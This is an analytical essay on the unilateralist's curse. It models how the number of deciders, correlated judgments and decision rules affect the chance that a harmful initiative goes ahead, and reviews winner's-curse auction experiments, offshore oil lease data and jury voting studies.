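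A shared pessimism of 2 has the same effect on the chance of action as raising everyone's threshold by 2. With five deciders and s = 1, an initiative worth +1 then goes ahead 57.8% of the time and one worth −1 goes ahead 0.7% of the time. If initiatives are worth zero on average, letting any of the five act alone does best at this level of pessimism, gaining 0.26, compared with 0.10 for a single decider and 0.07 for a majority vote.

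Bostrom and colleagues reconcile their argument with history by suggesting that scholars in the past may have been far too deferential to authority, so the curse may have brought the amount of unilateral action closer to the right level. They think this bias against independent thought has probably weakened in science since the Enlightenment. Scientists now win prizes for being first and original, so the curse may be more dangerous in science than it used to be.

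Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, contrasts the principle of conformity with the work of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who blames conformity for many bad group decisions. Freitas-Groff suggests that people may conform too much when they decide alone but about the right amount when any of several people could act. If so, deliberately conforming more in the second case would make them conform too much.

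Five deciders who correct for the curse twice could lose nearly all the benefit of correcting once. Their average gain is 0.211 with no reluctance and 0.332 with the optimal threshold of 1.13. If instinct had already raised their thresholds to 1.13 and they then added the same correction again, their gain would fall to 0.215, and the initiative worth +1 would go ahead only 42% of the time instead of 95%. Freitas-Groff admits that the best degree of conformity is hard to know, and does not measure how much people already conform. The argument is a good reason to measure this before recommending more caution to everyone.

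Bostrom and colleagues warn in the working paper that if people still defer too much, adopting the principle of conformity might be like putting a new boot on the left foot while keeping an old moccasin on the right. They would prefer to remove both biases together, if possible.

They also consider the possibility that humanity was lucky. Many people over the centuries may in effect have been making one large bet that science and innovation would turn out to be beneficial, and a single bet can succeed even if it was unwise at the time. It would be more surprising if thousands of separate bad bets had all paid off. If luck explains the record, they argue, people today should adopt the principle, but if reluctance explains it, people should first check whether that reluctance is still there. The luck explanation is coherent but very hard to test, since more examples from the same history would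 belong to the same bet.

### Rare catastrophes

A few enormous losses could outweigh these average gains. Suppose that initiatives are worth zero on average, except that one in a thousand also carries a hidden loss of 500 that affects nobody's judgment. Five unilateral deciders launch five sixths of all initiatives, so their hidden losses average 0.42 per initiative and turn their average gain of 0.21 into a loss of 0.21. A single decider launches half and still gains 0.03 on average, while five veto-holders launch a sixth and gain 0.13.

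Hidden benefits of the same size would reverse this result. If one initiative in a thousand were worth an extra 500, unilateral action would do best and vetoes would do worst. So a large possible loss breaks the symmetry only if no equally large possible gain balances it. There is some reason to expect this imbalance when the worst outcome is permanent, because others may later find a benefit that one group missed, but nobody can try again after a disaster that destroys everything.

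Hornbein accepts the need for particular caution in some areas, such as sharing weapons technology. He argues that the possible harms are already widely understood, and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor part of the danger. He would rather hear arguments about specific harms than a general warning that encourages people to defer. The model supports him when few people can act. But with a thousand deciders, there is a 74.1% chance that at least one will launch an initiative three spreads below neutral, so it isn't enough for the typical person to understand the harm.

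History is least informative about losses of this kind. If one initiative in a thousand carries the hidden loss, a record of two hundred initiatives has an 82% chance of containing no such loss. Anyone who judged unilateral action by that record would probably find that it had done more good than harm, even if its true average effect were negative.

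## What changes when judgments are not independent

The formula for the chance of action assumes that deciders' errors are independent, but in practice they are often correlated. Governments rely on the same climate models, and scientists in one field read the same papers. Bostrom and colleagues concede in a note to the working paper that real deciders' information will probably not be independent. Correlated errors make the number of deciders matter less, but they also make votes and shared estimates less reliable.

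### A shared part and a private part

Suppose that each error has two parts. The shared part is the same for everyone and might come from a climate model that all twenty governments use. The private part differs from one decider to the next. Each judgment is then

V + s × (√r × C + √(1 − r) × E)

where C is the shared part, E is the private part, and both follow a standard normal distribution. The number r is the correlation between any two deciders' judgments. At r = 0 there is no shared part, and at r = 1 there is nothing else. The square roots keep the spread of each person's judgment at s whatever r is.

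To find the chance of action, first hold the shared part at some value c. Only the private parts now vary, and they are independent, so multiplying is valid again. Each decider refrains with probability Φ((z − √r × c)/√(1 − r)), and all N refrain with that probability to the power N. Then average over the values c can take, giving likelier values more weight:

P = 1 − average over c of Φ((z − √r × c)/√(1 − r))^N

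The familiar case has V = −1, s = 1 and five deciders. If r is 0.5 and c is +1, each decider refrains 66.1% of the time, and somebody acts 87.4% of the time. If c is −1 instead, each refrains 99.2% of the time, and somebody acts 3.9% of the time. Averaged over all values of c, somebody acts 41.4% of the time.

| Correlation r | At least one of five acts | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 5 |
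| 0.25 | 49.5% | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 3.1 |
| 0.75 | 32.5% | 2.3 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 1 |

At r = 1, the five always reach the same judgment, so the four extra deciders add no risk. The 15.9% risk from one person's fallibility remains at every level of correlation.

The *effective number* in the last column is the number of independent deciders that would give the same chance of action. It equals ln(1 − P)/ln Φ(z).

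Suppose that a hundred officials could each start a programme, but ninety of them adopt the opinion of the same adviser and the other ten judge for themselves. There are eleven separate judgments, so the effective number is 11. If the programme is two spreads below neutral, somebody starts it 22.4% of the time, compared with 90% for a hundred independent officials.

Counting the people on each side in such a group can be very misleading. If the adviser opposes the programme and the ten independent officials all favour it, the count is ninety to ten against, and the ten look like reckless unilateralists. But the ninety all reflect the adviser's judgment, so there are only eleven separate judgments, and ten of them are in favour. If all eleven are equally reliable, the ten are far more likely to be right.

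The theorem about large groups still holds when the correlation is partial (r below 1). As deciders are added, somebody's private error will eventually be large enough to lead them to act, so P approaches 100%, but this takes many more deciders. At z = 1, about 13 independent deciders give a 90% chance of action, but with r = 0.5 it takes more than 200. The thousand cities that might release aerosols had a 74.1% chance of action at z = 3 when their judgments were independent. With r = 0.5 that falls to 17.2%, the same as for about 140 independent cities.

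The effective number of deciders also depends on how bad the initiative is. Five deciders with r = 0.5 count as 3.1 independent ones when the initiative is one spread below neutral, but as 4.5 when it is three spreads below. Approving something that bad usually takes a large private error on top of the shared one, and two people seldom make such errors at once. The group's risk of acting is therefore close to the sum of its members' risks. Correlation lowers it only from 0.67% to 0.61%, which gives a small group hardly any protection against the worst initiatives.

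Correlation is also hard to see in a single decision. The shared part moves all the judgments together, so someone who collects five judgments of one initiative sees only the private differences. With r = 0.5 and s = 1, these have a spread of about 0.71. An observer who mistook that for the full spread and assumed independence would estimate the chance of action at 33.6%, when it is actually 41.4%. Estimating r requires a record of many initiatives whose true values later became clear, and such a record may not exist for rare and dangerous ones.

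### What correlation costs

Groups that think alike may seem safer, since fewer of their members will break ranks. However, their agreement is also weaker evidence.

*Why Are Experts Correlated?*, a paper on judges whose opinions overlap, describes how Clemen and Winkler measured this in 1985. They asked how many independent experts would leave a decision maker with the same error variance as a given number of correlated ones. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* adds that consulting many experts often doesn't pay, because each extra one soon contributes almost nothing. For a plain average of N equally correlated judgments, the equivalent number is

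N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

With a correlation of r = 0.5, averaging five judgments is as useful as averaging 1.7 independent ones. Averaging a hundred is as useful as averaging 1.98, and adding more never raises this figure above two. But when any one person can act, five people pose the same risk as 3.1 independent deciders at z = 1, and a hundred pose the same risk as 10.7. Correlation therefore reduces the benefit of consulting many people more than it reduces the danger of letting many people act.

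Averaging cancels private errors but not the shared one. If infinitely many people with r = 0.5 pooled their judgments of the initiative worth −1, they would still wrongly approve it 7.9% of the time. *Modeling Expertise in Group Decisions* proves that when members are equally accurate, the average of their judgments has a smaller squared error if those judgments are less correlated. Lundberg, writing on expertise in groups, shows that with some kinds of dependence an infinitely large group may do no better than one member. Voting can be worse than pooling information, because many poorly informed people who think alike can outvote a few who know more.

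Intelligence about Iraq before the 2003 war is an example of a strong shared error. A report quoted by Sunstein found that analysts' presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes was so strong that they didn't use the procedures meant to challenge such assumptions, including "red teams" and devil's advocates. Adding more analysts with the same presumption would have made the conclusion look better supported without making it more likely to be true.

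Suppose nineteen governments oppose releasing aerosols and a twentieth is in favour. If all twenty judgments are equally correlated, with r = 0.5, the nineteen objections carry only as much information as 1.9 independent ones. But the twentieth government's judgment contains the same shared error, so the best joint estimate is still the plain average of all twenty. Correlation makes that average less certain, but it doesn't give the dissenter's judgment extra weight. The dissenter has a better case if it used a different model from everyone else, as the ten independent officials did.

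A group that decides jointly should therefore want its members to think independently, but that independence raises the risk when any member can act alone. Members can get the benefit without the added risk if they form their views separately and then act together. Sunstein quotes another passage with similar advice, which is against making important forecasts in ordinary meetings. It describes a structured way of combining independent forecasts as "invariably more accurate". "Invariably" is surely too strong, but people who write down their estimates before talking at least can't copy the first speaker.

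### Five ways for five people to decide

Every decision rule selects or constructs one judgment, and the group acts if that judgment is above zero. In a group of five, it is the highest judgment when anyone may act, the second highest when two must approve, and the median under majority vote. The table shows where this deciding judgment lies for five independent people when V = −1 and s = 1, and the chance that they launch the initiative. The last column gives that chance for r = 0.5.

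| Rule | Average of deciding judgment | Its spread | Chance of action | With r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | +0.16 | 0.67 | 57.8% | 41.4% |
| Two must approve | −0.50 | 0.56 | 18.1% | 21.1% |
| One fixed person decides | −1 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Majority vote | −1 | 0.54 | 3.1% | 10.6% |
| All judgments pooled | −1 | 0.45 | 1.3% | 9.8% |

Letting one fixed person decide reduces the number of deciders to one but doesn't narrow the spread of that person's judgment. Requiring two approvals still lets all five propose the initiative, but the most optimistic member can no longer act alone, which prevents most of the harm from having several deciders. Majority voting and pooling also remove the effect of having more deciders, and they narrow the spread. None of these rules moves the average judgment towards the true value if everyone is biased in the same direction. An individual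 threshold instead changes the distance between the average judgment and T by raising T, and a threshold set for five independent deciders would be too cautious if they all made the same judgment.

Requiring two approvals looks only slightly worse than leaving the choice to one person when an initiative is bad, and it is much better when the initiative is good. With V = +1, five independent people who need two approvals go ahead 99.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for one person deciding alone.

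The two-approval rule is about as dangerous as a fixed decider when errors are independent, and it is also the only rule in the table that becomes more dangerous than a fixed decider when they are correlated. A second approval is a weaker check if the second person tends to make the same mistake as the first. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2009), in *Optimal Jury Design For Homogeneous Juries With Correlated Votes*, found a general pattern behind this. For a jury of equally able and equally correlated members, there is a voting quota at which correlation has no effect on accuracy. More correlation makes a correct verdict less likely below that quota and more likely above it. When any one of five people can launch a harmful initiative, the quota for a correct verdict is the highest possible, because the group avoids the mistake only if all five judge correctly.

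In the normal model, correlation between judgments reduces the performance of a majority vote, and r = 0.5 more than triples the error rate. The vote is still better than one person's judgment unless the correlation is perfect. Bostrom and colleagues are a little too reassuring when they write in a note, citing Krishna Ladha, that a certain level of correlation does not reduce the vote's performance.

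In *Unilateralist*, a mailing-list message, Sandberg (2012) compared the rules over many initiatives, with true values centred on zero. He measured how much a group loses compared with people who know the true value. He wrote that one decider loses about half as much as five naive ones, that rational thresholds halve the loss again, that majority voting halves it once more, and that pooling reduces it slightly further. The exact losses are 0.188 for five naive deciders, 0.117 for one decider, 0.067 with rational thresholds, 0.047 with majority voting and 0.035 with pooling. His order is right, but the reductions are smaller than the halvings he described. Sandberg added that he intuitively disliked the conclusion that people should defer to consensus rather than strike out gloriously on their own.

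*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses that voting helps rational deciders too. If the fifteen rational deciders with 75% accuracy voted and each reported their signal honestly, they would launch a bad initiative 1.7% of the time, rather than 42.6%.

All this assumes that everyone accepts the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations, four of which agree to abide by a vote on a geoengineering project while the fifth intends to go ahead regardless. With V = −1 and independent judgments, the fifth nation's refusal raises the chance of action from 3.1% to 17.0%. They ask whether the other four should exclude it from the vote. In this model, exclusion would not change the outcome. If the fifth nation is in favour, it acts anyway, and if it is against, three of the other four must approve whether or not its vote counts. The better argument for exclusion, which they also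 give, is that it might encourage nations to accept the result.

If the deciders can't communicate, each can try to predict how a vote would go and act only if a majority would approve. Perfect predictions would make this as good as a real vote. People tend to overestimate how much others agree with them, but Bostrom and colleagues still expect the rule to help. Suppose each decider's guess at the typical judgment lies halfway between their own judgment and the true average of −1. A decider then acts only if their own judgment is above +1, and at least one of five does so 10.9% of the time. That is much worse than a vote, but much better than the 57.8% that results when each decider simply follows their own judgment.

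Armstrong thinks existing institutions would do much of this for geoengineering. International negotiations are long and tedious, but governments share information and estimates of the benefits while they bargain. Negotiations usually end when the powerful parties accept the result, at least grudgingly, and overrule the few remaining objectors, so the process is closer to a weighted vote than to giving every party a veto.

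A cruder safeguard is to look for a fixed number of objectors and go ahead only if you can't find that many. This is biased because the number of objectors depends on how many people you could ask. Suppose a hundred people have independent opinions about an initiative worth +1. About sixteen will wrongly think it harmful, so a rule that stops at five objectors will block it 99.98% of the time. Setting the number far above half lets harmful initiatives through. If it takes ninety objectors to stop an initiative worth −1, it will go ahead 93.5% of the time. The rule has to compare the number of objectors with the number of supporters, as a vote does.

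Deciding whose opinions to count is harder. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which two of the three people able to take an action favour it, while almost all of the millions it would affect oppose it. Those able to act are often easy to identify, but limiting the vote to them here gives the opposite result from a wider vote. Bostrom and colleagues leave the question open, and it can't be settled by arithmetic, which shows only that adding voters improves accuracy if they bring separate errors and not if they bring the same ones.

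### When nobody has acted yet

Deciders often also know that nobody else has gone ahead. If the others considered the initiative and turned it down, their inaction is evidence against it, but they may never have thought of it.

Suppose an initiative is worth either +1 or −1, with equal probability, and a scientist judges it to be good. Knowing only that her judgment is positive, she should be 84.1% confident. Four colleagues, who are naive and whose errors are independent of hers, could also have acted but have not. Her confidence after allowing for their inaction depends on how likely each of them was to have considered the initiative:

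| Chance that each colleague considered it | Her confidence that it is good |
|---|---|
| 0% | 84.1% |
| 10% | 79.9% |
| 50% | 45.4% |
| 100% | 0.7% |

So the same silence can be almost no evidence or almost conclusive evidence. It is also weaker evidence if her colleagues lacked the means to act, feared punishment, or all took their view from the same person.

Herrera and Hörner (2012), in *Biased Social Learning*, study this problem in a model where people can see investments but not refusals. Their opening example is a referee who receives a paper from a journal and wonders whether other journals have already rejected it. In the model, people come across an opportunity at random times, each with some private evidence, and must immediately decide whether to invest. In one version, the first investment ends the game, so it closely resembles a unilateral initiative.

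The longer an opportunity has gone unused, the more people have probably seen it and passed it up, so each newcomer needs stronger private evidence than the last to justify acting. An idea that anyone could have carried out for fifty years deserves more suspicion than one that became possible last month. But this inference works only if people know roughly how often others come across the opportunity, and Herrera and Hörner assume that they know the exact rate. Someone who overestimates the rate will be too cautious.

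Even rational newcomers make many mistakes if their evidence is weak. In one of Herrera and Hörner's examples, the most favourable evidence anyone can have multiplies the odds that the opportunity is good by 2.7. If good and bad opportunities are equally common and the two kinds of error are equally costly, their formulas imply that somebody eventually takes up a bad opportunity 61% of the time, and everybody passes up a good one 14% of the time. In this example, a public register of refusals would reduce investment in both good and bad opportunities and improve the average result, but with some other distributions of evidence it would do the reverse.

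*Aggregate information cascades* (Guarino, Harmgart and Huck, 2011) proves that, in equilibrium, accumulated silence can't lead everyone to refuse regardless of their own evidence. In its model, people choose in a random order, don't know their place in it, and see only how many others have invested. The result holds for the same reason as it does for rational deciders who can't communicate, which is that silence carries no information if everyone would refuse anyway.

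The incentive to follow a favourable signal can be tiny, though. Suppose that each signal is correct 70% of the time and that everyone before you acts on theirs. If nobody has invested, you may be first in line, or everyone before you may have had an unfavourable signal. Averaging over the places you might occupy in a group of n, and adding your own favourable signal, gives odds that the investment is good of

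(1 − 0.3^n)/(1 − 0.7^n)

The odds are 1.48 to 1 for three people, 1.03 to 1 for ten and 1.001 to 1 for nineteen, so in a large group silence almost exactly cancels one favourable signal.

Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck (2024), in *Social learning with partial and aggregate information*, tested this on 195 people in London. Each participant stated in advance what they would do for every possible signal and number of earlier investments, so they couldn't infer their place in the order from the passing of time. With a favourable signal and no earlier investments, they invested 71% of the time in groups of three, 46% in groups of ten and 41% in groups of nineteen, whereas the theory predicts 100% for all three group sizes.

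The result for large groups is less striking because the mistake cost participants so little. A correct choice earned £7, so at odds of 1.03 to 1, refusing to invest cost about ten pence on average, and in the groups of nineteen it cost less than a penny. Still, Cavatorta and colleagues found that participants inferred too much from others not investing, even after allowing for how the others behaved. Many people with favourable signals did not invest, so the absence of investments was weaker evidence than it is in the theory, and participants had more reason to invest than the odds above imply.

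## What experiments and auctions show about real deciders

The London participants could see that nobody had invested yet. Scientists who have each made the same dangerous discovery usually can't see what the others have decided, so each has to work out what being the only one to act would imply. Economists have studied this kind of reasoning mostly in *common-value auctions*, where the object is worth the same to every bidder but nobody knows exactly how much.

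### Oil leases and jars of coins

The subject began at the oil company Arco. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, Arco once won every lease it bid on in a sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and three of its engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, had the job of preventing a repeat. In 1971 they argued that oil companies were earning poor returns on offshore leases because the firm that won a lease tended to be the one that had most overestimated its value.

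*Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel, 2003) recounts that many economists doubted this because it implied that large companies kept making the same expensive mistake. Another possible explanation for the claim was that oil companies wanted to persuade one another that they were all overpaying, so that they would all bid less.

Records of real sales can be hard to interpret. In early federal lease sales, firms lost money on average on tracts that attracted seven or more bids. They may have ignored the number of rivals, or they may have allowed for the usual number, since most tracts drew fewer than six bids, and so bid too high when more firms turned up. In the second case, they would have had the same problem as twenty deciders who each believe there are only four.

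Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, tested the effects of both the spread of judgments and the number of bidders in classroom auctions. They ran 48 auctions with 419 business students, who bid on jars of coins or paper clips. Every jar was worth $8, but the students didn't know this. Each student learned how many people were bidding in their group, from 4 to 26, and wrote down a bid, a best estimate and a range they were 90% sure contained the true value.

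The average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. The students underestimated the value by nearly $3 on average, yet the winners overpaid by about $2.

Individual students barely lowered their bids when they were more uncertain or faced more rivals. A student whose 90% range was a dollar wider bid about three cents less, and the number of rivals had no significant effect. Winning bids, however, rose by $3.61 for each extra dollar of average uncertainty about a jar and by 18 cents for each extra bidder. To keep the winning bid from rising, every student would have had to lower their bid by those amounts.

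On these estimates, going from the least to the most uncertain jar added about $5 to the winning bid, and going from 4 bidders to 26 added about $4. So a 27% increase in uncertainty had a larger effect than increasing the number of bidders more than sixfold. In the model, uncertainty similarly has a larger effect than the number of deciders for initiatives that most people think are bad.

The exact numbers are not very reliable. The experiment used only four kinds of jar, and students tended to give higher estimates for the kinds they were more uncertain about (a correlation of 0.74), so it can't fully separate the effect of uncertainty from that of a higher average judgment. A few extremely high bids also influenced the results, and uncertainty and group size together explained only 18% of the variation in winning bids.

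The students' uncertainty was also a poor guide to how much they disagreed. Jars with wider 90% ranges tended to have more widely scattered bids, but the relationship was weak. Deciders who want to correct for the curse have the same problem, since they can't observe the spread of judgments and have to guess it from how unsure they feel.

### What bidders learn from losing money

The students played each kind of auction once and saw no results until the end, so they might have learned with practice and feedback. Kagel and Levin (1986) ran a series of auctions with feedback in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*. The computerised object's value was drawn at random, and each bidder received a private estimate that could be wrong by up to a known amount in either direction. After each auction, the bidders saw all the bids, all the private estimates and the true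 value. Losses came out of a starting cash balance, and anyone who ran out of money had to stop.

Kagel reports that when complete beginners took part in this kind of auction, winners lost an average of $2.57 over the first nine auctions of eleven experiments, while fully rational bidders would have gained $1.90. About two fifths of the participants went bankrupt. In all, 59% of bids were higher than the object would be worth, on average, to someone who held the highest estimate, so the losses weren't due to a few reckless people.

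The bidders in the 1986 experiments had already taken part in at least one earlier series. They did well in small groups and badly in large ones:

| | 3–4 bidders | 6–7 bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit of the winner | $4.32 | −$0.54 |
| Average profit if everyone bid rationally | $7.48 | $4.82 |
| Winning bids too high for someone with the highest estimate | 19% | 54% |

Some of the fall in profit was unavoidable, because more bidders means stiffer competition. But moving to the larger groups would have reduced rational bidders' profit by $2.66, and it reduced the real bidders' profit by $4.86. The real bidders responded to extra rivals by bidding more, when they should have bid less.

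The correction they needed was fairly small. If estimates can be wrong by up to $12 in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely, the highest of four estimates is too high by $7.20 on average and the highest of seven by $9.00. Bidders who had learned roughly the right discount for four people apparently didn't know that it should change with the number of bidders, or in which direction. Kagel concludes that people learn what works in a particular setting and don't readily transfer the lesson to a new one.

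People do improve with much more practice. *Common Value Auctions with Insider Information* (Kagel and Levin, 1999) describes its "super-experienced" bidders as having largely overcome the winner's curse. But in auctions that Kagel reports with similar bidders, their share of the profit available to rational bidders still fell from about half in groups of four to only a fifth in groups of seven.

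Part of the improvement also comes from the worst bidders dropping out. Kagel, Levin and colleagues (1989), in *First-Price Common Value Auctions*, found that average profits became positive only after people had gained experience and the worst bidders had gone bankrupt. Bankruptcy removes careless bidders from an auction, but nothing similar removes a careless government or laboratory, at least until it has carried out a harmful initiative. One careless member can account for most of a group's risk.

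Hansen and Lott objected that the overbidding might be rational. Bidders couldn't lose more than their cash balance, so someone nearly out of money could gamble at the experimenters' expense. The objection is good in principle, and would apply even more strongly to deciders who bear little of the harm they cause, but it doesn't explain these results. Nearly all the bidders had enough money that overbidding didn't pay, and the incentive to gamble should have been stronger in small groups, where people actually bid more cautiously. Lind and Plott also found the winner's curse in auctions that almost eliminated bankruptcy.

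Lind and Plott also found that, although people lost money, their bids were closer to rational bids than to completely naive ones. Most people probably correct for the winner's curse, but not enough. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, even a partial correction helps.

### When other people's doubts are visible

Bidders do better when they don't have to imagine what the others think. In an English auction the price rises until only one bidder is left, so everyone can see when the others drop out. Levin, Kagel and Richard compared English auctions with sealed-bid auctions, using inexperienced bidders. In groups of seven whose estimates could be wrong by up to $12, winners lost $3.75 on average with sealed bids and $1.80 in the English auction. Seeing others withdraw roughly halved the loss but didn't remove the curse, since a rational bidder would have made a profit in both auctions.

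The bidders behaved as if they were averaging their own estimate with the estimates implied by earlier withdrawals. Averaging is easy and gives almost the same answer as the subtle reasoning that the theory requires, which the bidders hadn't worked out.

Kagel and Levin found something similar when they announced the lowest private estimate before people bid. In theory this should raise prices, because rational bidders already allow for their own estimate being the highest, and the announcement reduces the uncertainty that makes them bid cautiously. Prices rose in groups of three or four. In groups of six or seven they fell by $1.79 on average, because the most optimistic bidders had been paying too much and the announcement brought their estimates closer to the true value.

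These results are useful for deciders who can communicate a little but can't hold a vote. Someone about to act may gain more from hearing one colleague's low estimate than from being told to think about what colleagues would say. But people don't always interpret visible restraint correctly. The London participants could see that nobody had invested but not how pessimistic anyone was, and they overreacted.

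### Oil companies in federal auctions

Businesspeople don't necessarily do better than students. Construction executives suffered from the same curse in laboratory auctions, although they were competing to supply something at the lowest price rather than to buy it. But they didn't have the staff, records and time that a company uses to prepare a real bid.

The strongest evidence that real organisations can make the correction comes from Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*. They studied 1,260 tracts off Texas and Louisiana that received bids between 1954 and 1970. Nobody had drilled in these areas, so firms had to rely on seismic surveys. Hendricks and colleagues used production records up to 1991 to estimate what each tract had been worth. Researchers almost never have such an estimate for a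 unilateral initiative.

The average winning bid was $6.2 million, in 1982 dollars, and the average tract turned out to be worth $10.5 million after drilling costs and royalties. Firms bid less than they expected a tract to be worth, and they bid less aggressively when more than six large firms were interested in the area, an adjustment the laboratory bidders failed to make.

The main test uses cases where a firm's bid equalled the highest rival bid, so a slightly different bid could have changed who won. Hendricks and colleagues worked out what a profit-maximising firm must have believed such a tract was worth, given how its rivals usually bid, and compared that with the tract's actual value. On tracts with many potential bidders, the data were consistent with rational bidding but not with a model in which firms looked only at their own surveys and ignored what winning would imply about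 the tract's value.

On tracts with fewer potential bidders, firms bid too much because their average estimate of the tracts' value was too high, not because they failed to allow for rivals. They seem to have handled the harder problem of accounting for the number of competitors, but made a mistake that a lone bidder could also have made.

These results are hard to reconcile with the complaint Arco's engineers made about the same industry in 1971. The difference may partly come from how one measures profit. Oil prices rose sharply after 1973, which may have led firms to extract more than they could have expected when they bid. That would make the tracts look like better bargains than they seemed at the time. Hendricks and colleagues also discounted future income at 5% a year, and a company that wanted a higher return could have been disappointed with the same tract.

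They also assume that a tract has roughly the same value to every firm. If each firm had its own value for a tract, a rival's low bid would be weak evidence that the winner had overpaid. *Common Values, Unobserved Heterogeneity, and Endogenous Entry*, a later analysis of US offshore leases, supports the assumption that values are at least partly common. According to the paper, researchers can miss this if they ignore differences between tracts that bidders could see but the data don't record.

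Oil companies had several advantages over most unilateral deciders. They bid on hundreds of tracts and found out afterwards which ones contained oil. They also employed scouts to watch rival firms, so they had a fair idea of who was exploring an area, even if they didn't know who would bid on a given tract. A scientist with a dangerous result is unlikely to have made a hundred similar decisions, and has no scouts to report what other scientists are working on.

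Firms can also be too cautious. *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse* (Hendricks, Porter and Tan, 2003) shows that when firms can collude, fear of the winner's curse can stop them from bidding, so worthwhile trades don't happen. The equivalent for deciders would be a good initiative that nobody carries out because everyone takes the others' hesitation too seriously.

### Juries that must agree

A jury experiment is closer to the unilateralist's case than an auction is, because the jurors all earn more if the group gets the verdict right, while each bidder wants the object for themselves. When conviction must be unanimous, a vote to acquit is like carrying out an initiative. A juror who has evidence of innocence but votes guilty is like a decider who thinks an initiative is good but holds back because of what the others may know.

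*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) found that many ordinary people do this. Individual jurors took account of the unanimity rule broadly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory predicts. The verdicts fitted the theory less well, because juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, and the theory had predicted the opposite.

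A calculation shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a jury has six members, each with evidence that is correct 70% of the time, and the two kinds of wrong verdict are equally bad. In theory, a juror whose evidence points to innocence should vote guilty about 65% of the time. Here is what happens if real jurors do so less often, while those with evidence of guilt always vote guilty:

| Votes guilty despite evidence of innocence | Innocent defendant convicted | Guilty defendant acquitted |
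|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.07% | 88.2% |
| 40% of the time | 3.8% | 69.6% |
| 65% of the time, as in theory | 18.6% | 48.5% |

If four votes were enough to convict and everyone followed their own evidence, the jury would convict 7.0% of innocent defendants. In theory, unanimity is therefore much worse for the innocent than majority rule. But if jurors vote against their evidence only 40% of the time, less often than the theory predicts, unanimity becomes the safer rule. A moderate departure from the theory by each juror greatly changes the chance of conviction because all six must vote to convict.

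Jurors also have little reason to get the proportion exactly right, because in equilibrium a juror with evidence of innocence does equally well on average with either vote. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both the individual votes and the verdicts with a model called *quantal response equilibrium*, in which people make mistakes more often when they lose less by making them.

For unilateral initiatives, the last column matters more than the rate of convicting the innocent, because acquitting a guilty defendant corresponds to carrying out a harmful initiative. Jurors who vote guilty 40% of the time despite evidence of innocence would acquit a guilty defendant 69.6% of the time, compared with 88.2% for naive jurors and 48.5% for rational ones. Although these jurors understand the problem and correct for it, as a group they would still be wrong in most of the harmful cases.

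Later experiments suggest that partial correction is typical. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries and a stricter standard of proof than earlier work, reports that people vote strategically, but generally less than Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. In *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, Li and Suzuki (2015) did not tell participants how reliable their evidence was, and people still voted strategically. This is reassuring because real deciders almost never know their own error rates, though the participants did know the voting rule and could see that one vote might settle the outcome.

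### How much experts disagree

None of these experiments measures how widely experts' judgments of an important initiative vary, but oil leases give a rough idea of how much specialists can disagree. Before a sale, about six firms would typically share the cost of a single survey of a large area. They received the same data, and each then rejected at least half of the tracts, but they rejected different ones. Hendricks and colleagues say that interpretations of the data varied considerably from firm to firm. Tracts on which all twelve of the largest firms and consortia were potential bidders received only 4.25 bids on average, including those from smaller firms.

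Some of those differences came from follow-up surveys and budgets, so they don't measure only disagreement. Bids are even harder to interpret. In one Alaska sale, according to Pacific Standard's *There's a Name for Why the Winners in an Auction Often Overpay*, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. That is a large gap between companies with a lot of money at stake, but the winners were by definition the most optimistic or determined bidders, and two firms chosen at random would differ less.

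*Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams* (Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, 2020) came closer to isolating differences in method. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave seventy teams the same brain scans and asked each team to test the same nine hypotheses. No two teams analysed the data the same way, and their conclusions varied substantially. Some teams reached different conclusions even though their intermediate maps of brain activity were very similar.

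The teams disagreed because they chose different ways to analyse the scans. They all had the same evidence, so more consultation about the facts would not have removed the disagreement. Their maps were similar, but each team had to turn a continuous result into a yes or no. When results lie close to the threshold, modest differences in method are enough to put teams on opposite sides of it, so even a spread that looks small can matter.

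The study doesn't give a value of s for the model, because testing a hypothesis about the brain is different from estimating an initiative's benefit. To estimate the risk of a particular initiative, someone would have to ask many qualified people to rate its value independently, on a common scale, before they had talked to one another. For the initiatives that worry people most, asking might mean revealing the dangerous information.

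### What carries over from auctions

The most awkward difference between auctions and initiatives is that bidders want to win. As Bazerman and Samuelson point out, someone with many rivals may think they have to bid close to their full estimate to have any chance. A person acting for the common good has no such reason, because it doesn't matter to them who carries out a good initiative. The rise in bids that Kagel and Levin saw in larger groups may therefore exaggerate how badly well-meaning deciders would respond to numbers. (Scientists who want to publish first are more like bidders.)

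Second-price auctions avoid this problem. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so nobody has to trade a bigger profit against a better chance of winning. Rational bidders should bid less when there are more rivals, but Kagel reports that people did not change their bids as the number of bidders grew. This result is probably the better guide to unilateral deciders. Without competitive pressure, people seem to ignore the number of others rather than adjust to it in the wrong direction.

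Most auctions have a winner however low the estimates are, so they show how wrong the highest judgment tends to be, but not how often it is high enough to make someone act when everyone should refrain. Oil lease auctions are a better match because the government set a minimum price. Typically about half the tracts in a sale attracted no bids, and a tract without bids corresponds to an initiative that nobody thinks is worth carrying out.

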